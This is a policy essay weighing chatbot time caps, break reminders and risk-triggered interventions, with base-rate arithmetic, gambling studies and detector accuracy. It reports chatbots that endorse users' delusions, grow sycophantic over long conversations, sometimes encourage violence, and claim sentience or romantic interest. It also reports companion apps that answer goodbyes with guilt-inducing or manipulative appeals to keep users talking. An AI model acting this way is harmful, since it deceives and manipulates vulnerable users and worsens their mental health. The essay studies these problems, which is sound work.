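A reminder that users can dismiss takes most of them a few seconds, so even a small benefit could justify it. A cap that locks adults out needs a much larger benefit. It could easily stop dozens of people who are in no danger for each person at risk, and some of the people it locked out would be in distress. Whether the burden on other users is proportionate, as Premise 4 requires, therefore depends heavily on the kind of limit.

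### Who has long sessions

Most chatbot conversations are short. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found a median of three exchanges in shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and a median of one in those with Perplexity, an AI search engine. The mean for Gemini was 11.2, so a few long conversations must have raised the average. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that two-turn conversations make up over 60% of those in two public collections of chat logs, though it adds that people increasingly use chatbots for coding, research and planning, which take many turns.

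A cap would affect only the longest sessions, and little public data exists on them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* gives no figures for them. These studies also count messages per conversation rather than hours per person, which is what a daily cap would limit, so a programmer who opens 20 short chats in a day looks like 20 light users in their data.

The evidence on what people use longer conversations for is somewhat better. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their transcripts. Writing was the most common subject, but conversations about tutoring, health, personal reflection and creative ideas had the most turns on average. Long conversations therefore include a good deal of study and creative work. People who wanted privacy probably avoided a service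 that recorded them, so the sample may underrepresent the most personal conversations.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that the user had an emotional or psychological need, such as for relationship advice. In affective conversations with 50 or more messages from the user, people worked through trauma and conflicts at work, discussed whether AI is conscious, and collaborated on creative projects. But the study deliberately left out delusions and extreme patterns of use, and it didn't follow individual users, so it can't be used to estimate what share of people who chat for six hours a day are doing something useful.

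Data on disabled users are even scarcer, but a time limit could disadvantage those who type slowly. Someone who types 40 words a minute can write 1,200 words in half an hour. Someone who types 10 words a minute needs two hours to write as much, which is the full daily limit under California's coming law for minors. A parent can raise that limit, but an adult under a similar cap might have to prove a disability to get more time. A cap on the number of messages would treat the two typists alike.

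Some people talk to chatbots for the company itself. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a disabled woman who talks to ChatGPT a great deal and saves her limited energy for the people she can see. She said that losing it would leave her "more alone and more sad" and would not give her a full social calendar.

Companies would struggle to exempt good uses and limit only bad ones, because a good use can turn into a bad one. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for self-development, and then for deeply personal matters. Within eight weeks he was severely manic and believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict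 the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. An exemption for students would have covered him at the start, when a limit might have helped him most.

### How many others a cap would stop

Few users are at risk in any given week, so even a cap that affects only a small share of the other users will mostly stop people who are not at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users a week, which still appears to be the newest figure.

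Suppose a daily cap stops half of these people and 2% of everyone else. Both numbers are assumptions, since OpenAI hasn't said how long either group spends on ChatGPT. Among a million weekly users, 700 would show signs. The cap would stop 350 of them and about 19,990 other users, or 57 others for each person at risk. With 800 million weekly users, it would stop about 280,000 people at risk and 16 million others.

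The table shows how many others the cap would stop for each person at risk under different assumptions.

| Share of other users stopped | Stops 25% of those at risk | Stops 50% | Stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| 2% | 114 | 57 | 32 |
| 10% | 571 | 286 | 159 |

A company can't choose the two percentages independently. Lowering the cap from six hours to two would stop more people at risk, but also many more programmers and students. If the cap went from stopping 50% of people at risk and 2% of everyone else to stopping 90% and 10%, it would stop almost twice as many people at risk, but nearly three times as many others for each of them.

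The 0.07% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If only half of the flagged users were really at risk, the ratio would double to about 114. But a cap might also help people with other problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If they also needed the cap, and it stopped half of them, the ratio would fall to about 18, assuming nobody was in both groups.

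The cap also may not help every at-risk person it stops. If it helped one in ten of them, it would stop about 570 other people for each person it helped.

### What each interruption costs

Fifty-seven interruptions could be a trivial burden or a very heavy one, depending on how long each lasts. If a reminder takes five seconds to read and dismiss, 57 of them take less than five minutes. Forced breaks of 15 minutes would take about 14 hours in total. If a cap deprived each person of three hours of useful work or conversation, the total loss would be 171 hours, or more than four working weeks, for each at-risk person it stopped.

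Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, or about 1,000 waking hours. Counting only hours, the cap would have to prevent one such stay for every six at-risk people it stopped to break even. The reminder would have to prevent one for every 12,700 or so at-risk people who saw it.

This comparison is crude. It leaves out the fear, the damage to families and, in some cases, the deaths that make psychiatric emergencies much worse than the same number of lost hours. It also treats all lost hours as equal, although a student may finish the essay tomorrow while a programmer with a deadline that night may lose a client. Still, a reminder can be worth having even if it rarely works, while a cap has to work often. The difference between one in six and one in 12,700 is so large that a good deal of error would not change this conclusion.

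These figures cover only the people a limit interrupts. Delays and other kinds of friction can affect everyone from the first message, though less severely, by adding time or effort to ordinary tasks.

### Cutting off someone in distress

A cap would stop some people who are vulnerable in other ways. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about twice the share with signs of psychosis or mania. If the cap also stopped 2% of the users with suicidal signs, it would lock out about 24,000 of them a week. Many would be talking about something else when they reached the limit, but some would be in the middle of a crisis.

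Morrin warns that ending such a conversation abruptly may be harmful. Psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when they stop treatment early or when someone else ends it. When a patient and therapist repair a break in their relationship, the patient tends to do better. Callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, and a sudden disconnection can interrupt that improvement and prevent the follow-up. Morrin compares a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult.

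The psychotherapy research has a selection problem, because patients who drop out may already have been doing badly. Morrin also acknowledges that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful. Therapists themselves end nearly every session by the clock, but their patients know when the session will end and when the next one is, and a good therapist won't raise a painful subject in the last five minutes. So the research is a better argument against ending a conversation without warning than against time limits in general. A cap with a warning 20 minutes before the end would avoid part of the problem, though the conversation still couldn't run over in an emergency, as a therapy session can.

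Tang and colleagues studied how people experience chatbot refusals, the closest thing to a sudden lockout that many users have encountered. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. Participants read accounts of refusals and rated the effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for the first few hours, which is slightly harmful, and 4.07 for the longer term, which is almost exactly neutral. The accounts came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly report bad experiences.

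Interrupting a conversation can direct one person to better help and leave another with none. One man in the study became angry and sad when ChatGPT refused to continue, and felt that he was losing a friend. He later thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, but he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The disabled woman was reluctant to call a crisis line because she feared that it would trace her location or that the police would come.

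Refusals may also hurt more than time limits. Several people felt that a refusal blamed them for what they had said, and a therapist in the study thought a depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that the shock of rejection could put a distressed person in more danger. A cap that stops everyone after the same number of hours gives users less reason to take it personally, though that may not comfort someone who is lonely in the middle of the night.

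How much someone in crisis loses when locked out also depends on how well the chatbot was responding. In tests by Moore and colleagues, chatbots more often failed to discourage self-harm as the conversation grew longer. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A lockout may protect a user from an unreliable chatbot, but locking them out of a reliable one removes support when they need it.

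### When a companion disappears

People who are attached to a chatbot can suffer when they lose access to it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as likely written by teenagers. One user described having a panic attack after waking to find the site down. Another couldn't bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement.

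Users can feel a loss when a model changes, even if the service keeps running. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many users protested, and one user in the Reddit study compared the update to an unwanted breakup. OpenAI later restored GPT-4o for paying users.

Some of the young people had also lost access because of age restrictions. Not all of them objected to limits, and some wanted companies to block sexual content for minors. But they thought it was wrong to take away comfort and creative writing as well, and one said the app had helped with their mental health until the restrictions came in. They wanted time to adjust and something to replace what they had lost. Character.AI did give minors some time, phasing out open-ended chat over a few weeks.

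These posts can't show how common such distress is, because the researchers found them by searching for words associated with attachment and overuse. The posts can also be read as evidence for limits. Panic at an outage suggests that the user had become dependent, and other users in the same study described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends. A limit might hurt these users at first and help them later, but the study did not follow anyone over time. A daily cap is also milder than losing a companion permanently, because the user can return to it the next day.

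It is unclear how much isolated people gain from this company. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that some users gained confidence that carried over to their dealings with other people, but about a third described negative consequences, including shame. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which longer sessions were associated with more problematic use and more loneliness. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether long sessions make people lonely or lonely people talk for longer.

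A randomised trial avoids that problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games, so the average user might lose little under a cap. But the word games were more habit-forming than the chats, which weakens the argument that companions need a cap because they are addictive. The average result also may not apply to people like the disabled woman, who without ChatGPT would often have no conversation at all.

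### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Even a notice that takes seconds to dismiss may hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. In a February 2026 opinion article, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argued against laws like New York's, which require repeated notices that a chatbot isn't human (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*).

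- People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion isn't human, and they become attached anyway. Namvarpour and colleagues also found that this knowledge did not prevent guilt or grief.
- People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. A reminder might encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, adds that these disclosures don't have the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.
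- Someone who feels alone may feel worse on being told that their only source of support is a machine. In the most extreme case, a person might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. The researchers cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed that wish.

Others want more reminders. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent ones during emotional conversations, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that systems that encourage personal disclosures make clear that a chatbot has no feelings and can't replace human care. That study found lower well-being among people who disclosed more to companions, but it didn't test whether reminders help. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo haven't shown that reminders do harm either, and they want research on when to show or withhold them.

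Pacing limits can avoid the dispute fairly easily, because a break reminder doesn't have to mention what the chatbot is. OpenAI only asks users whether it's a good time for a break, so the argument about loneliness applies much less to its reminder than to New York's notice. People who think the chatbot is conscious may need to hear that it isn't, but a fixed timer can't identify those users.

All of this evidence on harm to vulnerable users is indirect. Psychotherapy, crisis lines, refusals and outages are analogies for a time limit, as gambling is. Anyone who discounts the Norwegian experiment because chatbots aren't slot machines should discount the therapy research too, since chatbots aren't therapists either. The gambling studies at least tested forced breaks, while none of the studies here tested a time limit. Still, this evidence gives companies good reason to measure distress when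 they test a cap, and to warn users before it takes effect.

### Privacy

Identity checks affect far more people than a cap does. In the base-rate example, the cap stopped about 20,000 people in a million. If a company had to identify everyone to enforce it, all million would have to give up some privacy. That is more than 2,800 other people for each at-risk person the cap stopped. A cap for minors has a similar problem, because adults may have to prove their age to avoid it.

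Privacy matters more for chatbots than for most products because people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. A man in Tang's study found it easier to be honest with a chatbot because he didn't have to wonder what somebody would think. An identity check could link what he said to his legal name. One user in the Reddit study left a platform that asked for a face scan, fearing that hackers could expose or identify them. If that user needed protection, the platform's limits could no longer provide it.

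Ambrose proposes a less intrusive method for children. A parent would record that a device belongs to a child, and the device would signal this to apps and websites. Adults would not have to prove anything, and chatbot companies would not have to collect more personal information. Because the system is optional, it would miss children whose parents never used it. It also couldn't add up an adult's hours across several companies. A cap on each account would need no identity check but would be easy to get round, and more effective caps are likely to reduce users' privacy more.

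### Should adults decide for themselves?

An adult can read, write or play chess until dawn without anyone's permission. The autonomy objection is that adults should have the same freedom to talk with a chatbot, and that neither the state nor a company should decide how much is enough. Someone in a manic episode may be unable to make that choice well, which is a reason to intervene in their case but not to override the choices of the 57 other people in the example.

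The public health argument for limiting everyone starts from the number of users. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, quotes Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, as saying 0.07% can be "quite a few people" when a product has hundreds of millions of users. If companies can't identify those people early, a measure that covers everyone may be the only way to reach them in time. Morrin compares testing only a chatbot's final reply for safety with aiming alcohol programmes only at people who already have jaundice. Supporters of general limits can extend the comparison to closing times, which inconvenience moderate drinkers to reduce harm among heavy ones.

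But the number of people interrupted also grows with the number of users, to 16 million each week in the example. The comparison with alcohol also assumes that more use generally means more harm. Heavy drinking damages the liver whatever the drinker's reasons, but there is no evidence that ten hours of programming with a chatbot gives anyone delusions. Without such evidence, the public health argument can support a mild measure for everyone, such as a reminder, but not a daily lockout for adults.

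Some users would welcome more help stopping. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two Reddit communities by theme. The largest group, about 39%, concerned difficulties with self-control, including dependence, relapse and ways of cutting down. That is unsurprising, since one of the communities is r/ChatbotAddiction, but it shows that limits don't always conflict with autonomy, because a person who decides in the afternoon to stop at midnight may want a tool that enforces that decision.

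Voluntary limits would respect that decision, but in gambling only about one customer in a hundred sets one when prompted. A company could instead require every user to choose a daily limit, with "no limit" as an option, and delay any increase until the next day. Most programmers and writers would lose only the few seconds it takes to choose. Brooks would probably have chosen no limit once he believed in his discovery, but he might have set one earlier, when he was using ChatGPT for recipes.

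## Limits triggered by signs of risk instead of the clock

A limit that starts only when a user shows signs of trouble would interrupt far fewer people than a cap applied to everyone. The best example from gambling is encouraging, but its trigger is a simple count of deposits. Software that looks for delusions in chat messages makes many more mistakes than a deposit count does, so its flags are a reasonable basis for changing the chatbot's replies but a poor one for locking someone out.

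### An hour's break after ten deposits

In August 2021 the online gambling company Skillonnet introduced a 60-minute break on its British casino sites for anyone who made ten deposits in one calendar day. The break began at the tenth deposit, and the player could not deposit or bet until it ended. In *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) compared the 27 days before the change, when players could continue freely after a tenth deposit, with the 27 days after it.

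Over the two periods, 2,021 players reached ten deposits at least once. The table counts each day on which a player did so.

| | Before the break existed | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a player reached ten deposits | 1,461 | 1,533 |
| No further deposit that day | 27% | 68% |
| No further bet that day | 0.1% | 45% |
| Deposited the next day | 58% | 59% |
| Bet the next day | 66% | 71% |

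The effect is the rise of 41 percentage points, not the full 68%, because more than a quarter of players stopped after ten deposits even when there was no break. The study wasn't randomised, but the company made no other major changes to the sites, and players in the two periods had deposited and lost similar amounts before the tenth deposit. The change was also sudden. On the first day of the study, 39 of 56 players deposited again after their tenth deposit, compared with 22 of 76 on the first full day of the new rule.

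The rise in stopping play, from 0.1% to 45%, is less impressive than it looks. People who have just paid money into a casino account almost always bet it, so the earlier figure was bound to be close to zero. The break came while players still had unused money in their accounts. Some may have bet it the next day, which would help explain why next-day betting rose significantly.

"Stopping" also means only that a player made no further deposit before midnight. A player whose break began at 11:15 p.m. could not deposit again that day, so they counted as having stopped even if they wanted to continue. Players whose session before the break fell between 1 and 5 a.m. were more likely than others to deposit again, probably because they had most of the day left.

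The effect didn't last. Auer and Griffiths looked again, in the last week of each period, at the players who had reached ten deposits in the first week. They found no significant difference in how much these players deposited or bet, or in how long they played. Of those who had faced the break, 49% were still betting on the sites, compared with 41% of those who had not. In their discussion, Auer and Griffiths reverse these figures and conclude that the break drove customers away, but the counts in their results (163 of 333 and 124 of 301) show that a larger share of the players who had faced the break were still betting.

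The study can't show how much of the same-day effect came from the length of the break and how much from its trigger. In the Norwegian experiment by Hopfgartner and colleagues, longer forced breaks led to longer voluntary pauses, and Skillonnet's break was four times as long as the longest one tested there. But people who make ten deposits in a day may also be more ready to stop, perhaps because they have already lost the first nine. Nobody appears to have run a trial that could separate the two effects by randomly assigning breaks of 15 or 60 minutes, some after ten deposits and others after an hour of play.

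Even with a record of every bet, the researchers could hardly predict which players would deposit again that day. Their model used 21 measures, including age, losses and time of day, and explained 2.3% of the variation.

### What would the tenth deposit be in a chat?

Software can count deposits without interpreting them. The nearest equivalent in a chat is night-long use, since a company can see from timestamps alone that someone has sent a message every few minutes from midnight to six. This trigger would have flagged Irwin, but it would also flag night-shift workers and students with a deadline. It still depends on time, though it is more selective than a daily cap.

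Other signs depend on what people write. Rising certainty is closest to the harm, but no single message can show a rise, so the software would have to compare a user's messages over hours or days. Claims of sentience are easier to spot. All 19 users in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. People writing science fiction do the same, but exempting fiction would be risky, because one of the 19 began by writing stories and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

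Talk of withdrawing from other people may be the hardest sign to detect. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had with the companion chatbots Character.AI and Replika, looking for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. Language models detected 12 of the 14 well enough to meet the researchers' standard, but missed every example of the other two: saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people, and returning to the chatbot compulsively. These two behaviours are especially relevant to pacing limits, but the conversations contained only five examples of the first and one of the second, too few for a fair test.

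A sign can be a poor trigger even if software detects it perfectly. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations, but the researchers found evidence of harm in only 12. A system that acted on any one of them would therefore have been wrong at least five times out of six. Most of these behaviours concern dependence, but excited talk about a discovery is probably just as common among people who are in no danger.

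### How software labels a message

The tool that Moore and colleagues built at Stanford uses a language model to read one message and the three before it. The model receives a definition of the behaviour, with examples that do and don't fit. It gives a reason, quotes the relevant words and scores the match from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as a match for most behaviours, but the threshold is 9 for labels about suicide and violence, and for a few others.

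The tool's precision is the share of its flags that most human raters agree with, and its recall is the share it finds of the messages they would flag. For user messages that endorse a delusion, Mehta and colleagues report a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80, so a third of the flags were wrong and the tool missed a fifth of the delusional messages. The table gives figures for some of the other labels. The figures are rough because Moore and colleagues tested each label on only 20 messages.

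| What the tool looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a delusion | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| User feels alone or cut off | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The tool did best on the chatbot's own claims of sentience. A company can train the chatbot not to make those claims, which doesn't require judging the user.

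Human raters often disagreed too. Three people rated each message, and their agreement was 0.53 for users' delusions and 0.60 for chatbots' messages on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three agreed on only 13 of the 20 user messages. The raters were on the research team and knew the definitions well, so outsiders would probably agree even less. Better software can only partly solve this problem, because people disagree about the right answer.

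The tool would perform worse in real use than in the table. Half of the test messages were drawn from those the tool had already flagged, which made true examples unusually common. In the randomly drawn half, precision across all 28 labels fell to 0.39, with 30 of 49 flags wrong. Even these messages came from people who had experienced delusions, and true examples would be much rarer among ordinary users. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for a person to check.

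### Small errors over a thousand messages

In that random sample, the tool wrongly applied a label to about 12% of the messages that didn't fit it. The table shows the chance that a much better detector would wrongly flag a healthy user at least once.

| Share of ordinary messages wrongly flagged | After 100 messages | After 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
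| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |

A system that locked people out after a single flag would eventually lock out almost every heavy user. Waiting for several flags close together works much better. If the system acts only when it flags three messages in a batch of 20, and it wrongly flags 1 message in 100, then about one batch in a thousand will contain three false flags. A healthy user who sends 1,000 messages therefore has about a 5% chance of being interrupted. In the logs of the 19 harmed users, the software labelled about 15% of user messages as delusional. At that rate, the system would act within 60 messages about 94% of the time.

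Errors don't occur at random, although this calculation assumes they do. A novelist whose chatbot plays a sentient robot might set off the detector in every scene.

Because so few users are at risk, most flags would still be wrong. If the system caught 80% of those at risk in a given week and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 18 other people for each person at risk it caught. That is considerably fewer than the 57 in the earlier example of a daily cap, but the response to a flag has to do little harm to those 18.

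### What should follow a flag

Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require more evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one. The mildest response they suggest is for the chatbot to ask for the user's opinion before giving its own.

A pause is more intrusive, and if the earlier arithmetic is right, it only delays a false belief unless the user sees contrary evidence in the meantime. Unlike a timed pause, one triggered by signs of risk also implies that something is wrong with the user.

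Starting a fresh context addresses the chatbot's contribution to the problem. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found that more earlier messages led to more delusional replies, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had already given such replies in the conversation. Starting again may therefore be more effective than deleting only the worst replies. But a false alarm would make a programmer lose hours of useful context.

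A second opinion from a model that hasn't read the conversation would avoid that loss. Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check, and a request like that is much easier to recognise than a delusion. The company could send only the claim the user wants checked to a separate copy of the model and show the user its answer. Brooks eventually did much the same by asking Gemini. Nobody seems to have tested this as a safety feature, and a user could still take the answer back to the original chat, where the chatbot could explain it away.

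Some experimental evidence supports changing the replies. Shimgekar and colleagues scored each message from their simulated users for delusion-related language, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the chatbot the score before it answered. Among simulated users based on people from forums about paranoia and similar experiences, scores rose by about 0.02 per turn without this information but fell by almost as much with it, in all three models. The chatbots given the score became more cautious and stopped building on the users' premises. Without it, users' scores rose fastest in conversations about whether reality is fake, where the chatbots often remarked mildly on how hard it is to prove what is real.

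The result shows that a chatbot can respond usefully to a warning. It doesn't show that a real person would calm down, because the simulated user was a language model and may just have followed the chatbot's change of tone. Anthropic's long-conversation instructions to Claude were a similar measure, and real users complained that the instructions made Claude cold. Still, a cautious reply harms a wrongly flagged novelist much less than being locked out would.

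Serious cases may need a person to step in. In the 19 users' logs, chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56% of the messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. They discouraged violence after 17% of the messages about violence towards others and encouraged it after 33%. Many of these users had repeated crises, so Moore and colleagues doubt that showing a phone number is always enough. They suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that the researchers also want lawmakers to set clear rules for when a company must escalate a crisis.

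Human review would be practical only for rare and fairly reliable flags. If a service with 800 million weekly users wrongly flagged 1% of them each week, and each review took ten minutes, the false alarms alone would require about 33,000 full-time reviewers. Flags for suicidal thoughts are better candidates for review. Two researchers who checked the flags in the logs confirmed 69 of the 81 for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

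Ending the conversation is the most drastic response, and Morrin warns that doing so abruptly may cause harm. Morrin would judge such measures partly by whether the person later accepts support, which companies can't learn by counting refusals.

### Do models hold their ground?

Long conversations need interrupting less often when the chatbot resists false claims more reliably, but recent tests suggest that many models still give in to such claims.

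In *FIGS* (2026), which scores whole conversations for sycophancy, only 6% of the failures came in the first reply. Even if failures were spread evenly over five replies, 80% would come after the first. But more than half came in the last two replies. A test with a single question would have missed nearly all of the most severe failures, because 99% of them came after the first reply.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compared single questions with longer exchanges about medicine in five models that anyone can download. On average, sycophantic answers rose from 2.53% on single questions to 6.99% in longer exchanges. The rate in longer exchanges ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also stayed below 1% on single questions, so models don't inevitably give way to users in either setting.

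*DelusionEval* found similarly wide differences on real conversations that had gone wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% for GPT-5.4-mini. Using a larger model or allowing more reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no clear difference. Models released since then may do better or worse.

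The method may also be unfair to the better models. Moore and colleagues always continued from the original transcript rather than from the tested model's own replies. A chatbot that would have challenged the user at the start therefore had to respond in the middle of a spiral that another chatbot had helped create.

Tests in which the model's own replies shape the conversation avoid this, but they are usually short. Morrin describes one with 12 turns that scores each reply by whether it corrects, continues or amplifies a delusion. Anthropic's test for suicide and self-harm apparently has 15 turns, while some conversations in the Stanford logs ran to more than a thousand messages. The results Anthropic published in December 2025 were overall scores, which can't show when a model starts to fail. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also supports judging whole conversations, because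 each reply may look harmless while the user is plainly getting worse.

### When the user says goodbye

Companies can also remove features that keep people talking after they have decided to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Using a list of 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl", they found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was over half.

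The researchers then tested six popular companion apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and say goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of the 1,200 farewells with an emotional appeal. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photograph, and others described holding the user back.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such appeals increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the baseline was presumably low because people who have said goodbye don't usually write much more. Participants stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. The appeals also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a company may lose customers by using them.

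Removing these appeals to stay is easier to justify than any of the pauses. The trigger is the user's decision to leave, which software can often detect with a list of words, and nobody loses anything they wanted. California's coming law for minors covers these appeals, and adults have as much reason to want the same protection. The benefit may be modest for someone in a delusional spiral. The experiments measured what happened just after a goodbye, not total use or beliefs, and a man who thinks he is saving the world's payment systems may not try to leave.

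Affectionate replies may also prolong conversations. In the 19 users' logs, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots do neither. This rule would not require judging the user's mental health, but it would take away something that many people who are not in danger enjoy.

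### Private conversations and hidden states of mind

Detecting delusions means analysing private conversations for signs of mental illness. OpenAI must already do this in some form, since it has estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. Using the results to limit someone's conversation goes further, because a mistake then affects a particular person. Three of the 19 users in the Stanford logs believed that somebody was watching them, and a pause triggered by what they wrote would have given them some evidence for that belief.

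Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring could become surveillance if companies keep the results as profiles or use them to increase engagement. They recommend telling users about the monitoring, giving them some control and collecting as little data as possible. But a single message is weak evidence of risk, so a reliable trigger needs a record of the user's behaviour over time. A company could limit the intrusion by storing only the number and dates of flags and deleting them after a few weeks, though even that record would be sensitive.

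People may also change what they write. Someone who knows that mentioning suicide will bring in a reviewer may stop mentioning it or use a euphemism that the software might not recognize. The system would then fail to identify some of the people it was meant to help.

Morrin objects that a transcript doesn't reliably reveal a state of mind, and that objection would apply even if software labelled every message correctly. Some psychiatric patients whose thoughts seem disconnected from reality pose no risk to anyone. After a conversation is flagged, the chatbot could at least ask the user Morrin's questions about certainty and counterevidence. Some people would answer dishonestly or not at all, but the novelist could explain that the flagged messages were for a novel.
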